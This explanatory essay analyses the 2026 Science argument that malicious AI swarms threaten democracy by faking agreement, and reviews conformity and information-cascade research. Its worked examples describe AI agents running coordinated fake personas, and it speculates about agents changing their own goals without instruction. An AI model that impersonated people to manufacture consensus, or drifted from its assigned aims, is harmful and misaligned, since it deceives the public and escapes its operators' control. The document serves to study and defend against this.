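# Synthetic consensus: the argument that AI swarms harm democracy by faking agreement

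## What did the authors publish in January 2026?

Synthetic consensus is the false appearance that many independent people agree, created when one operator controls all the accounts that seem to agree. Companies and governments were paying people to pose as ordinary supporters long before chatbots existed. But in January 2026, 22 researchers argued in the journal *Science* that artificial intelligence could make this deception much cheaper and harder to detect, and that this threatens democracy. Three of them made the case again, more bluntly, in an essay for general readers.

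### The article and the essay

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), appeared in *Science* on 22 January 2026. It is a Policy Forum, the journal's format for arguments about policy, and has four pages and fifteen references. The authors use findings from earlier studies, not new experiments or data, to argue that a danger is coming, and they end with a list of remedies.

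Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) had posted the text under the same title eight months earlier, on 18 May 2025, as a preprint, a draft that scholars circulate before a journal publishes it. They revised it in June and October and posted the final version on the day the journal came out. The revisions mostly made the claims more careful.

Gary Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst published the essay *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* in Marcus's newsletter just after the *Science* article appeared. The essay has a narrower focus than the article, which describes about nine ways swarms can lead to political harm, including the harassment of journalists and the contamination of the text that future AI models learn from. The essay also mentions that contamination, but it mainly argues that democratic deliberation depends on people's voices being independent of one another, and that an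 operator who speaks through thousands of invented people destroys that independence.

Daniel Thilo Schroeder, of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, and Jonas Kunst, a professor of communication at BI Norwegian Business School, contributed equally to the article and are listed as its first and last authors. The authors' backgrounds are unusually varied. They include psychologists who study misinformation (Gordon Pennycook, David Rand, Sander van der Linden), researchers on social networks (Nicholas Christakis, Filippo Menczer), several computer scientists, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Audrey Tang is a former digital minister of Taiwan, and Maria Ressa is a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, is a well-known critic of inflated claims about AI, so his alarm does not come from a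 habit of overrating the technology.

Ressa joined late and is not among the 21 authors on an early version of the preprint. She also declares a related interest, as the founder of a data forensics consultancy. At least five of the fifteen references are to studies by members of the group. Specialists writing a policy piece can be expected to cite their own work, but this is a reason to check the studies rather than count the signatures, since by the paper's own argument 22 names under one text do not represent 22 independent judgements.

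### Some vocabulary

A large language model is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly. People talk to such a model when they use a chatbot. An AI agent is a large language model with a memory, a way of making plans, and the means to act. An agent with access to a social media account can read a discussion, post a comment, return to read the replies, and choose what to post next.

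A persona is the invented person a fake account presents, with a name, a face, a job and perhaps a favorite football team. In writing about social media, a botnet is a group of automated accounts run by one operator. (In computer security, the term means a network of hijacked machines.) Older botnets mostly repeated messages that people had written for them.

All this is a form of influence operation, an organised and usually covert attempt to change what a public believes or does. City St George's, University of London, where the coauthor Andrea Baronchelli works, used a narrower definition when it announced the article, describing influence operations as campaigns to manipulate how people perceive "consensus, credibility, and normality". That wording leans towards the authors' argument. The broader definition also covers the many influence operations that have simply tried to spread a lie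 or frighten somebody into silence.

Astroturfing is the variety closest to the subject here. It means passing off an organised campaign as spontaneous support from ordinary people. The name comes from a brand of artificial grass, because the campaign imitates a grassroots movement. Astroturfing doesn't require computers. For example, a firm might pay two hundred people to write to their member of parliament, each presenting themselves as a concerned private citizen.

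### What counts as a swarm

For Schroeder and colleagues, a malicious AI swarm is a set of AI-controlled agents that meets five conditions:

- The agents keep the same identities over time and retain a memory of past exchanges.
- They work towards common objectives, while each varies its tone and its material.
- They adapt in real time to engagement such as likes and shares, to signals from the platform, and to what people write back.
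- They need very little human supervision.
- They can operate on more than one platform.

To see how an AI swarm differs from a botnet, suppose a town council must decide whether to sell the public swimming pool to a developer, and the developer wants residents to seem in favour.

With an old-fashioned botnet, the developer's consultant writes one line, such as "Sell the pool and cut our taxes", and three hundred accounts post it within the hour. The accounts are a week old, and several share a profile picture. A resident asks one of them which shower is broken and gets no answer. By evening somebody has posted a screenshot of forty identical comments, and residents are mocking the campaign.

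With a swarm, the consultant sets the goal and checks in on Fridays. Thirty personas join the town's online groups in the spring, months before the vote. One is a retired bus driver who grumbles about parking, and another is a mother whose daughter swims on Tuesdays. For weeks they chat about roadworks and a missing cat. When the sale comes up, the bus driver supports it, and the mother says she is sad about it but mentions mould in the changing rooms. Her comment about the mould draws dozens of replies, while the argument about taxes draws none. Within a day other personas are bringing up the mould in their own words, including under the local newspaper's stories. When a real resident objects that the swimming club will have nowhere to go, two personas concede the point and ask about buses to the pool in the next town.

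The swarm in this story is deliberately a tenth of the size of the botnet, because a small community would notice a flood of newcomers. Schroeder told Live Science, for its article *Next-generation AI 'swarms' will invade social media by mimicking human behavior*, that the more sophisticated the bots are, the fewer of them an operator needs. Size is therefore a poor test of whether something is a swarm. The use of AI to write the posts is also a poor test, since the consultant could have asked a chatbot for three hundred different wordings of the line about taxes and still have had only a botnet.

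In October 2026, some of the same researchers, including Schroeder and Kunst, returned to this problem of definition in a paper on the risks for African countries, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists five properties that a system can have to a greater or lesser degree: there are several agents, they coordinate, they persist, they adapt, and they divide tasks among themselves with less continuous human direction than a conventional campaign needs. Unlike the January definition, this one no longer includes the ability to work across platforms. That change is sensible, because a swarm confined to one large messaging service could do all the harm that the researchers fear. The new definition also replaces "minimal" human oversight with some degree of autonomy, so it covers systems that people still partly steer.

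The October paper also sorts AI-assisted campaigns into four levels. In the swimming pool example, a press officer at the first level uses a language model to draft or translate posts. At the second, a human team runs thirty distinct personas and decides what each will argue. At the third, the agents themselves read the reactions and change the message or the target, with less supervision. At the fourth, they also revise their intermediate aims. They might drop the subject of mould and start working against the councillor who leads the opposition to the sale, although nobody told them to. The authors treat the fourth level as speculative and say explicitly that the first two fall short of a swarm. The distinction matters when reading reports of AI in political campaigns, because a fake account with AI-written posts may belong to any of the four levels, and no one can tell which from the posts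 alone.

AI developers also use "swarm" to mean a group of agents that split up a piece of work and do the parts at the same time. These swarms have no fake identities and no audience to mislead. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, a newsletter on AI research, reports an analysis by Toby Ord in which their main attraction is speed. In his analysis, four agents used about twice as much computation in total as a single agent but could, in theory, finish in half the time.

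### What synthetic consensus is

In the story of the pool, every post about mould in the changing rooms could be accurate, so a fact-checker would find nothing to correct. A resident who reads the thread would still come away with the false belief that many neighbours have thought about the sale and come to support it, because the posts seem to have more people behind them than they do.

That is the core of the concept, and it separates synthetic consensus from fake news. Schroeder and colleagues describe an ambitious version, in which the agreement appears to span political camps that normally share very little: "A chorus of seemingly independent voices creates a mirage of bipartisan grassroot consensus". The agents can also fake agreement without writing much, by liking a real person's posts so that a marginal opinion looks popular.

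How much of the danger comes from synthetic consensus is less settled than the publicity suggests. The *Science* article lists it first among the harms but does not rank them. The Max Planck Society's announcement, *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, describes it as the main danger, and Schroeder put it at the centre of his comment in *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), a release from the University of British Columbia.

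### What kind of claim the authors make

Schroeder and colleagues set out to separate documented trends from projections, and their wording mostly makes the difference clear. They report as fact that deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, video or sound, appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They use "may" and "could" when they describe what swarms will do to a democracy. They call these routes to harm "conditional claims", which depend mainly on the platforms. The harms become more likely where recommendation systems, advertising markets and moderation reward coordinated messages of unclear origin, and less likely if people move to smaller communities or rely more on news outlets that have to answer for what they publish.

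Schroeder and colleagues added much of this caution during revision. In an early version of the preprint, they wrote that citizens update their opinions based on what their peers seem to think, "not evidence". In *Science*, they wrote that citizens rely on their peers' apparent views "more than" on evidence. They also wrote in the early version that the illusion of a majority forms "within days", but they gave no period in the journal text. Both edits are small, but the first turns a claim that is plainly too strong into one that psychologists can test.

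A conditional warning is hard to refute outright, because if no swarm ever sways an election, the conditions may never have held. But the warning is right only if every link between the fake accounts and the harm holds, and researchers can examine each link separately without waiting for a swarm to appear.

The essay is less guarded than the *Science* article. Marcus and colleagues write of "today's swarms, now emerging" and insist that the matter is not hypothetical. Their example is a Russia-linked operation that used AI to impersonate Americans through 968 accounts on X, which the US Department of Justice said it had disrupted in July 2024. But the essay gives no evidence that those accounts adapted to their audience or ran with little supervision, as the definition in the *Science* article requires. In the October paper, Schroeder and colleagues wrote that there was still no clear evidence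 of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. They expected operations in which people and AI systems share the work to come first.

In the UBC release, Kunst said "We're not predicting outcomes", but added that the direction in which the capabilities are moving is clear. To Live Science, he spoke of warning "with a reasonable certainty" about a future development. These statements are consistent if he is reasonably certain about the technology but less sure how it will affect voters.

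Most of that caution was missing from the headlines. BI Norwegian Business School's *AI swarms threaten democracy* (2026) introduced the article as a warning of a "new existential threat". Live Science announced in its headline that swarms "will invade" social media, though its report notes that the researchers give no timeline. The Debrief's *“Malicious AI Swarms” Could Hijack Democracy* noted that full-scale swarms remain theoretical, but wrongly credited the essay to Kevin Leyton-Brown, who coauthored only the *Science* article. Neither news outlet quoted a researcher from outside the group of 22.

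## How does the argument run from fake accounts to harm to democracy?

Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst fit most of the argument into two paragraphs of their essay, and the *Science* article gives it about the same room. Neither text numbers the steps. Written out in order, they are:

1. People form their opinions partly by looking at what other people seem to think.
2. They take separate accounts for separate people, each of whom has made up their own mind.
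3. One operator can now run a large number of convincing personas.
4. The operator can therefore change what a community appears to think while its members' real opinions stay the same.
5. People then move towards the apparent opinion and pass it on.
6. Democratic deliberation depends on independent voices, so the operator damages the process by which a community makes up its mind.

Premises 1 to 5 describe how people and software behave, and researchers can test them. Premise 6 rests on a view of what democracy requires, which experiments alone can't settle. Someone could accept the first five premises but reject the sixth, arguing that politics has always been a contest between organised groups trying to look popular.

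### A candidate with four hundred new critics

In an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation, Filippo Menczer, one of the 22 coauthors, writes that a swarm could create a false impression of widespread, bipartisan opposition to a political candidate. This is easier to follow with invented numbers for a single town.

Helen Marsh is running for mayor. Over the autumn, 600 residents post about the race in the town's online groups, 360 for her and 240 against. Anyone who reads a fair sample would guess that 60 per cent of the people who care enough to write support her. Then a rival's consultant sets up 400 personas, some of whom sound conservative and some progressive, and gives the agents running them one firm rule, which is to post only opinions and true statements. The personas correctly point out that Marsh voted for the parking charges and missed eleven of the last 48 council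 meetings, which anyone can confirm from the minutes. Their other posts are opinions, such as that she seems cold or that the town could do with a change.

The groups now contain 360 voices for Marsh and 640 against. This illustrates premise 4, because her apparent support has fallen to 36 per cent although no resident has changed their mind yet.

Next, suppose 30 of Marsh's supporters decide that so many neighbours can't all be wrong, and begin repeating the complaint about the meetings. Another 60 still prefer her but stop saying so because they want to avoid an argument. Her apparent support drops to 29 per cent. If the platform now finds the personas and deletes all 400, the remaining posters split evenly, 270 to 270. Marsh doesn't get her 60 per cent back, because some real residents now repeat the complaint and others keep quiet about supporting her (premise 5).

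As in the story of the swimming pool, a fact-checker would find nothing to correct. If one agent mistakenly wrote that she had missed twenty-one meetings, a correction would remove that claim but leave 400 apparent critics in place. The residents are wrong about how many of their neighbours have turned against her, and nobody posted a claim about that.

The example shows harm to the way a society processes information, rather than harm from false content. If a campaign spread a lie about Marsh, voters would believe something untrue about her, and the remedy would be better evidence. In the example, they believe only true things about her but weigh them badly, because one line in the council minutes, repeated by 400 accounts, looks like the judgment of 400 people who each considered her record and found it wanting. Asking what the neighbours think of a candidate is usually a sensible shortcut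 for a busy person, but here the opinions that person finds come from the consultant.

Another coauthor, Andrea Baronchelli, makes the same distinction in his newsletter piece *When consensus becomes cheap*. He writes that false information is an attempt to change what people believe about reality, while manufactured consensus is an attempt to change what they believe about other people. *AI swarms could fake public consensus, quietly distort democracy*, from the press office of his university, City St George's, University of London, similarly describes an illusion that can shift beliefs and norms "even when individual claims are contested". Menczer thinks apparent agreement can make radical ideas seem mainstream even after the individual claims have been debunked.

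None of the three cites an experiment for this, but the reasoning holds up as long as "debunking" means correcting single claims. Other corrections would work better. A survey of the 600 residents would still find 55 per cent for Marsh, and publishing it would directly address the false belief. So would a report that one consultant ran 400 of the accounts.

Real campaigns will often mix the two harms, and some of the coverage does too. *AI swarm attacks*, heise online's news report on the *Science* article, says the danger lies less in individual false reports than in a gradual shift of social norms, but a few lines earlier it says the fake chorus "deliberately spreads disinformation".

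The anonymous blogger pixelraider correctly objects, in *AI swarms and the myth of the online public square*, that nobody can infer from "these accounts are fake" that "this view is fringe". Suppose Marsh had been unpopular from the start, with 240 residents for her and 360 against. The personas would push her apparent support from 40 per cent down to 24, and residents would conclude, correctly, that most of their neighbours opposed her. But they would have reached the same conclusion if she had been well liked. Their belief would no longer depend on what the town thinks, which is the damage premise 6 describes, even when voters happen to be right about the majority.

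### Where the empirical steps could fail

Premise 1 describes what psychologists call social proof, the tendency to treat what others say or do as a sign of what is true or proper. Kunst said in an interview for CXOTalk's *How AI Swarms Weaponize Disinformation* that we give an idea some credibility if other people believe it, and that swarms hijack this habit. Experiments on conformity test how strong the habit is and when it fails.

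But premise 1 covers two effects that Schroeder and colleagues distinguished in the early preprint, one working through social norms and the other through information. Social norms silenced the 60 residents who still thought Marsh was the better candidate but didn't want to be the odd one out. The 30 who switched took the crowd's view as information about her.

Only the second group was relying on the neighbours having formed their views independently. A resident who fears her neighbours' disapproval has the same reason to fear it whether they each thought the matter through or all copied their view from one newspaper, but a resident who treats their agreement as evidence should care a great deal about the difference. So a study showing that people conform to a majority supports premise 5, but doesn't by itself show that anyone has misjudged how much evidence the majority represents.

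Premise 2 also contains two assumptions people make, that each account belongs to one person and that each person speaks for themselves. A swarm makes both false. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, describe a kind of campaign, which they call cyborg propaganda, that makes only the second false. Real people post messages that an AI system wrote for them and a central organiser coordinated. In the paper's opening scene, an app sends five thousand users an alert that "the narrative on the tax bill is slipping", along with a caption written to suit each user's background and tone. Minutes later the topic is trending. Every account is genuine, so a check for bots would find none. Kunst and colleagues write that the organiser hides the "source" and "independence" of the apparent public mood.

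They contrast this with supporters who hold up identical signs at a rally. Onlookers can see that someone printed the signs, so they don't mistake the slogan for a thousand independent opinions. On this account, the deception lies in hiding that someone is directing the messages, and fake identities are just one way to do that. The degree of deception still differs. A real person who agrees to post a caption may well agree with it, so five thousand such posts carry some information about public opinion, whereas the consultant's 400 personas carry none. Kunst and colleagues also allow for a more favorable reading, in which ordinary people pool their influence against better-funded interests, much as a union does.

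On premise 3, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, the October paper on African countries, describes how an operator could combine identity cues, rather than rely on language alone, to make a persona pass for a member of the group it has joined. But effective operations still depend on networks with local roots, which is why the paper predicts that people and AI systems will share the work. This would make little difference for Helen Marsh. The consultant might need two or three locals who know which grievances are current, but the remaining steps would be unchanged. Kunst told CXOTalk that the challenge is no longer producing thousands of realistic agents but getting them to coordinate efficiently with some autonomy. Premise 3 requires only that one operator can manage many personas at an affordable cost, so it could hold without that autonomy.

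Premise 4 has a gap, because running many accounts doesn't mean that many people see the posts. In the *Science* article, Schroeder and colleagues cite the 2016 Twitter campaign by Russia's Internet Research Agency, a state-backed group posing as Americans. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The arithmetic about Marsh assumed that residents read a fair sample of the posts, but on a large platform a recommendation system selects what they read.

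pixelraider raises a different objection to premise 4. Talk of a false consensus implies that there was a true one to distort, and social media never offered that. The people who post about politics are few and unrepresentative, and anyone who wants to know what the public thinks can look at a poll. "There was never a clean signal to corrupt."

This objection is right about social media, but it damages the argument less than it seems to. Premise 4 requires only that people use online talk when they guess at public opinion, and a source that was already unreliable can still mislead them further. The objection does show that the effect should be smaller where people have better evidence. National elections have plenty of polls, but a race for mayor may have none and a dispute over parking charges almost certainly has none, so small places look more exposed than the talk of hijacked democracies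 suggests. People can also judge the public mood from what they see offline. Kunst suggested in the CXOTalk interview that large street protests could expose a swarm pushing the opposite line, because the mood online would clearly not match the crowds outside. He added that people might then stop trusting social media, which would be a loss for anyone trying to organise a protest there.

The two lead authors seem to disagree about premise 5. Schroeder told the interviewer that an operator might need only a few very convincing agents, not millions. He also described an agent that targets one well-connected person, since persuading somebody with a million followers might be easier than persuading all those followers directly. Kunst answered that an apparent majority really matters for which beliefs people consider adopting, and that there is "strength in numbers", though he agreed that numbers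 are not the only factor.

An agent that wins over an influential person is using ordinary persuasion under a false name. This can work without anyone misjudging how many people hold a view, so it doesn't need the argument's steps about apparent opinion. In the same interview, Schroeder brings up evidence that a chatbot can argue a person out of a conspiracy theory. That evidence therefore supports his route to influence much better than it supports synthetic consensus. The essay's argument works only if Kunst's answer is at least partly right.

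### What democracy needs from its voices

Marcus and colleagues support their claim about independence with the wisdom of crowds, the tendency of many independent judgements, when combined, to be more accurate than most of the individual ones. The tendency is real, and the mathematics behind it shows exactly how copying spoils it. But it is a little narrow as a foundation for premise 6, because it concerns questions with a correct answer, such as how many beans are in a jar, and whether Helen Marsh should be mayor is only partly that kind of question.

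A second difficulty is that deliberation consists of people influencing one another. If the residents of a town gave no weight to their neighbours' views, their voices would be independent, but there would be no deliberation. Baronchelli concedes the point: "Consensus is never simply a collection of independent opinions." He writes that movements grow when isolated people discover that others share their belief. He thinks democracies do, however, require some confidence that public debate reflects interactions among real people and real communities.

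That is a weaker condition than independence, and easier to defend. People cope well enough with influence they can see. A resident who finds the same party leaflet in every letterbox on her street counts it as one voice. She can't do the same with the 400 personas, because the consultant has hidden that they share a source. So premise 6 is stronger if it requires only that citizens be able to tell at least roughly how many separate people stand behind a view. Parties, unions and campaign groups can all meet that condition if they coordinate openly. This also gives a reply to the objection that politics has always been a contest to look popular.

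Another, simpler objection is that the consultant has an unfair advantage. Each of Marsh's supporters gets one voice in the town's groups, while the consultant gets 400. The essay has almost nothing on this. Kunst came close to making this objection in the CXOTalk interview, when he worried that influence would become very unequal and that real collective action would struggle to compete with AI swarms.

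### How the emphasis moved from draft to essay

In their May 2025 preprint, Schroeder and colleagues discussed social proof first, calling synthetic consensus the "immediate effect" of a swarm, and then covered the loss of independence in a separate paragraph. The *Science* article keeps that order. The essay reverses it, starting with independence as the thing democracy depends on and explaining a paragraph later that the damage spreads because people look to their peers.

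Schroeder and colleagues also qualified the passage on independence before it was published in *Science*. They now say that influence operations had already weakened the independence of voices, and that crude botnets already simulate agreement by repeating messages, so swarms worsen an existing problem. They say the effects may weaken where platforms stop rewarding herd signals. They also added that citizens may magnify the artificial consensus by sharing it, which is the second half of premise 5 and was missing from the corresponding paragraph of the draft.

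The account of the 2016 Russian campaign also softened between the draft and the version published in *Science*. The draft said that human labour, blunt messages and slow iteration had capped the campaign's reach, and that language models "remove those caps". The *Science* version does not attribute the campaign's poor results entirely to technical shortcomings, and says that AI "can help overcome" the limits of human operators. The draft's explanation was open to the objection that the campaign may have had little effect because voters are hard to persuade, which better software would not change.

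The *Science* text leaves out the draft's caution that, in the near term, human operators would still steer the swarms and the agents would adapt only to a limited extent.

The revision also brought the article closer to the essay in one respect. The *Science* version says defenders should examine who is behind the posts and how the accounts coordinate, rather than what the posts mean, which it calls putting "procedural legitimacy" ahead of "semantic truth". The draft already proposed looking for suspicious coordination, but didn't give this reasoning. This policy applies the distinction from the Marsh example, and it fits the essay's emphasis on independence better than it fits a worry about lies.

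The essay has the fewest conditions of the three. Marcus and colleagues write that when one operator can speak through thousands of fake accounts, "that independence collapses". They don't say that this depends on how platforms rank posts, or on whether people have other ways to learn what their neighbours think. But the essay is the most careful of the three on premise 1. Even in the softened wording in *Science*, peers outweigh evidence, whereas in the essay people update their views "partly" on social evidence. This weaker claim is enough for the argument, since in the story of Helen Marsh, 330 of her 360 supporters never changed their minds.

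## Why do people treat agreement as evidence?

Kunst told Live Science that humans are "conformist" and tend to "believe what most people do has certain value". The word "conformist" suggests a wish to fit in, but the rest of his remark describes something closer to reasoning, since what most people do can be a clue to what is worth doing.

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) gave these two motives the names psychologists still use. Under informational influence, a person accepts what others say as evidence about reality. Under normative influence, a person conforms to what others expect, perhaps to win their approval or escape their ridicule. Helen Marsh lost 30 supporters to informational influence, and another 60 kept quiet because of normative influence. Deutsch and Gerard noted that the two usually occur together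 but can occur separately. People sometimes agree aloud with a view they think is false, and they sometimes believe an opponent they don't want to please.

The difference matters in a democracy because people vote in secret. A resident who only pretends to have turned against Marsh can still vote for her, although hiding that support misleads the neighbours in the meantime. But if the resident has taken the crowd's agreement as evidence, they still hold the new opinion when they vote.

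### Ten voices and one operator

Following other people can be good reasoning. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows when. It is simplest to use with odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a reader sees a post claiming that the council's contractor overcharges for road repairs. She gives this a 20 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. She doesn't think much of online commenters, but she believes each of them is 1.5 times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. Each independent comment therefore multiplies her odds by 1.5. The first raises her estimate to 27 per cent, the second to 36 per cent and the fifth to 65 per cent. Ten comments multiply the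 odds by about 57.7, bringing them to 14.4 to 1, so she should be about 93.5 per cent sure.

She can multiply like this only if the commenters are independent, meaning that none of them copies another and no two take instructions from the same person. Whether the claim is true can still affect what they all write.

Now suppose that one operator runs all ten accounts and would have posted the claim whether or not it was true. The reader was just as likely to see the ten comments either way, so the fraction in the formula is 1 and the right answer is still 20 per cent. If the ten were real people who had all repeated what one neighbour told them, their comments would count as one, and the right answer would be 27 per cent. A reader who arrives at 93.5 per cent has done the arithmetic correctly and may be right about how reliable commenters usually are, but she is wrong about how many people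 she has heard from.

The same formula shows where social proof should be weak. A reader who starts out 99 per cent sure that the contractor is honest should be only about 37 per cent convinced of the overcharging after ten independent comments. If she starts out 20 per cent convinced of it but distrusts the commenters' group, and thinks they are only 1.1 times as likely to make the claim when it is true as when it is false, ten comments should bring her to 39 per cent. If real residents deny the claim, each denial can cancel one of the operator's comments. So an operator should do best on subjects where readers have no firm view, few people object, and the personas resemble people the readers trust.

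### How two early choices can decide the rest

The ten commenters stated what they believed, but people often see only what others did, such as which petition they signed or which post they liked, and have to guess at the reasons. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how sensible people in this position can all end up making the same mistake. An informational cascade occurs when a person does best to copy the choices she has seen others make before her, regardless of her own information.

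To see how one starts, suppose residents are deciding in turn whether to join a scheme for cheap solar panels. At the outset, the scheme is equally likely to be sound or a swindle. Each resident has a private hint, such as a cousin's experience with the firm, that is right 60 per cent of the time. Everyone can see the earlier decisions, but not the hints behind them.

1. Priya has a favourable hint, so she joins. The others can work out what her hint was.
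2. Tom joins if his hint is favourable too. If it is unfavourable, it cancels Priya's and he tosses a coin. In this case he joins.
3. Ruth has an unfavourable hint. But she knows that Priya's was favourable and that Tom's probably was, so the odds are still 8 to 7 that the scheme is sound. She joins.
4. Ruth would have joined with either hint, so the next resident learns nothing from her decision. He faces the same choice as she did and joins as well, and so does everyone after him.

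The residents in this queue are reasoning sensibly and don't care about fitting in, yet if a hundred of them join, their decisions reflect only the first two residents' hints. If each hint is right 60 per cent of the time, the crowd in the 1992 model has a 63 per cent chance of settling on the correct choice, hardly better than a resident deciding alone. If the residents could see one another's hints, they would eventually be almost certain to choose correctly.

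The model has no fake participants, but they are easy to add. If an operator controlled both Priya and Tom, Ruth and everyone behind her would join because of two choices that carried no information. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain in a later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, that if the first person is known to have slightly better information than the rest, the second will copy her at once and the cascade will rest on a single hint. This gives some support to Schroeder's idea of targeting one well-connected person, provided that followers also think that person is well informed.

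Cascades are also fragile. Ruth joined at odds of 8 to 7, so one more piece of credible bad news, such as a warning from a consumer group, could have changed her mind and the minds of everyone behind her. Cascades need crude choices too. According to the review, when people can adjust their actions by small degrees, those actions keep revealing something about their private information to others. A like or a signature therefore fits the model better than a comment in which somebody explains her doubts.

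In laboratory experiments, people stick to their own information more than the model assumes. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled nearly 30,000 decisions from 13 experiments in which participants received a private hint, saw other people's choices and earned money for choosing correctly. To earn the most, participants should have abandoned their own hint as soon as it was more likely wrong than right. The average participant did so only when the odds against the hint were greater than 2 to 1. At odds of 8 to 7, someone like Ruth would usually have trusted her cousin and stayed out.

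*The Wisdom Of Others*, a blog post on Overcoming Bias about these results, suggests that people resist copying because it makes them look unsure of their own information. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, argue that Weizsäcker may have made sensible choices look like errors by estimating the quality of the hints from the data, although the experimenters had fixed it and told the participants. If participants really are this stubborn, they help those who come after them, because acting on their own hints lets others see what those hints were.

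### People facing a majority

Weizsäcker's participants had reason to be unsure, but the best-known conformity experiments asked a question people could answer by looking. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes studies in which seven to nine male students sat in a classroom and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one were working for the experimenter and gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. People doing this task alone make mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. Asch's 123 real subjects gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8 per cent of the time, although about a quarter never did.

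Asch also varied the size of the majority. With one opponent, subjects answered wrongly 3.6 per cent of the time, with two 13.6 per cent, and with three 31.8 per cent. Adding more opponents, up to fifteen, made little difference. Unanimity mattered much more. If one other person gave the correct answer, errors fell to a quarter of their usual level. Errors also fell, to 9 per cent, when a dissenter gave an even worse answer than the majority.

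Both results complicate Kunst's remark that there is "strength in numbers". They suggest that a hundredth persona might add little to the pressure on a reader, and that a few real residents who speak up could remove much of it. Helen Marsh's remaining supporters were never alone like Asch's student, because hundreds of other people in the town's groups were still defending her.

When Asch interviewed his subjects afterwards, some who had yielded said they had decided that they were wrong and the group was right. Others said they hadn't wanted to spoil his results. Many suspected that the rest were following whoever spoke first rather than judging independently, but went along anyway, as one would expect if they were afraid of standing out. For reasons like these, *The effects of social feedback on private opinions*, a later laboratory study, argues that Asch's experiments only partly answer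 the question of how other people's opinions affect our own.

Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two motives by changing who could see the answers. They gave 101 New York students the same kind of task, with 24 misleading rounds. Students who sat face to face with three of the experimenters' helpers averaged 7.1 errors in the majority's direction. Others sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, while lights showed them what they took to be the other students' choices. They still averaged 5.9 errors. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that the students were treating the others' answers as information, though they admitted that many hadn't grasped that their own answers were anonymous.

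Two other changes had larger effects. When the experimenters kept the partitions but promised theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, errors rose to 12.5. Nearly half the students in that condition mentioned a sense of obligation to their group. When students behind the partitions first wrote their own answer on a sheet of paper, errors fell to 1.4. A voter who has already told her friends whom she supports may have similar protection.

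Four decades later, Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined the results of 133 experiments that used Asch's line task in 17 countries. On average, people gave the majority's wrong answer 29 per cent of the time, or 25 per cent in the studies that followed Asch's procedure exactly. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and it was generally higher in countries whose cultures put the group before the individual. Larger majorities had more influence, but Bond and Smith couldn't tell from the data whether the effect levels off, as Asch thought.

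Hiding people's answers from the majority made no significant difference to how much they conformed, which is surprising if people conform mainly to avoid disapproval. But only 14 of the experiments hid the answers, so Bond and Smith can't settle how much of the effect comes from that motive. In the American studies, people conformed less when the majority came from a group they didn't belong to, which suggests why an operator would give a persona identity cues that make it seem like a member of the community. However, this result disappeared when Bond and Smith included the other countries. Most of the subjects were students, and all 133 experiments put them in the same place as the majority, so none resembles reading comments on a phone.

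A recent replication, *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023), also tested political opinions. About 200 students in Bern each sat among five actors. Their error rate on the lines was 33 per cent, and paying one Swiss franc for each correct answer lowered it to 25 per cent. The students then answered five political questions aloud. When the actors all said that trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of the students agreed, compared with 29 per cent when the actors all said no. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points.

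That is a large effect, but the figure compares two unanimous groups pushing in opposite directions. No students answered the political questions without a majority in the room, so the effect of one faked majority, compared with none, could be much smaller. The students also never gave their opinions in private. Franzen and Mader point out that the questions were mild and that many students may hardly have thought about them before.

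Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, studied 58 participants' opinions on a real local dispute. After a group discussion of 30 to 45 minutes, 38 per cent changed their opinion, compared with 8 per cent of those who only received written information against their view. But people in a discussion also hear arguments, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of agreement alone.

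### Download counts and a single upvote

On social media, agreement often appears as a number beside a post. Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested the effect of such numbers in 2006 with a website offering songs by little-known bands. They divided visitors into separate markets, and people in each could see how often earlier visitors to the same market had downloaded each song. Bikhchandani and colleagues report in their review that the correlation between the popularity rankings in different markets was positive but very low. If people had chosen on quality alone, the same songs should have done well in every market. Early downloads, which were partly a matter of luck, had influenced later ones.

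In a 2013 experiment, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor added fake votes to a news site where readers vote on one another's comments. They gave randomly chosen comments one fake upvote as soon as they appeared. The next reader was 32 per cent more likely to upvote these comments than ones the researchers had left alone, and their final ratings were 25 per cent higher on average. A fake downvote had no lasting effect, because other readers corrected it. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to what a swarm can do by liking posts, because the upvote contained no argument and came from no visible crowd. But upvoting a comment takes almost no effort, and the experiment didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind about the subject.

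### Do people notice a shared source?

In the contractor example, we assumed that readers who knew the ten voices had one source would count them once. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested whether people do this. In each of five online experiments, 240 participants read short texts and rated their confidence in a claim on a 100-point scale. Some read four texts in favour, each citing a different source, and one against. Others also read four in favour and one against, but the four in favour all cited the same source. A comparison group read one text on each side.

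The table shows how many points higher the average rating was than in the comparison group.

| What participants read | Four separate sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax policy | 12 | 11 |
| News articles, with a question about the sources before the rating | 14 | 11 |
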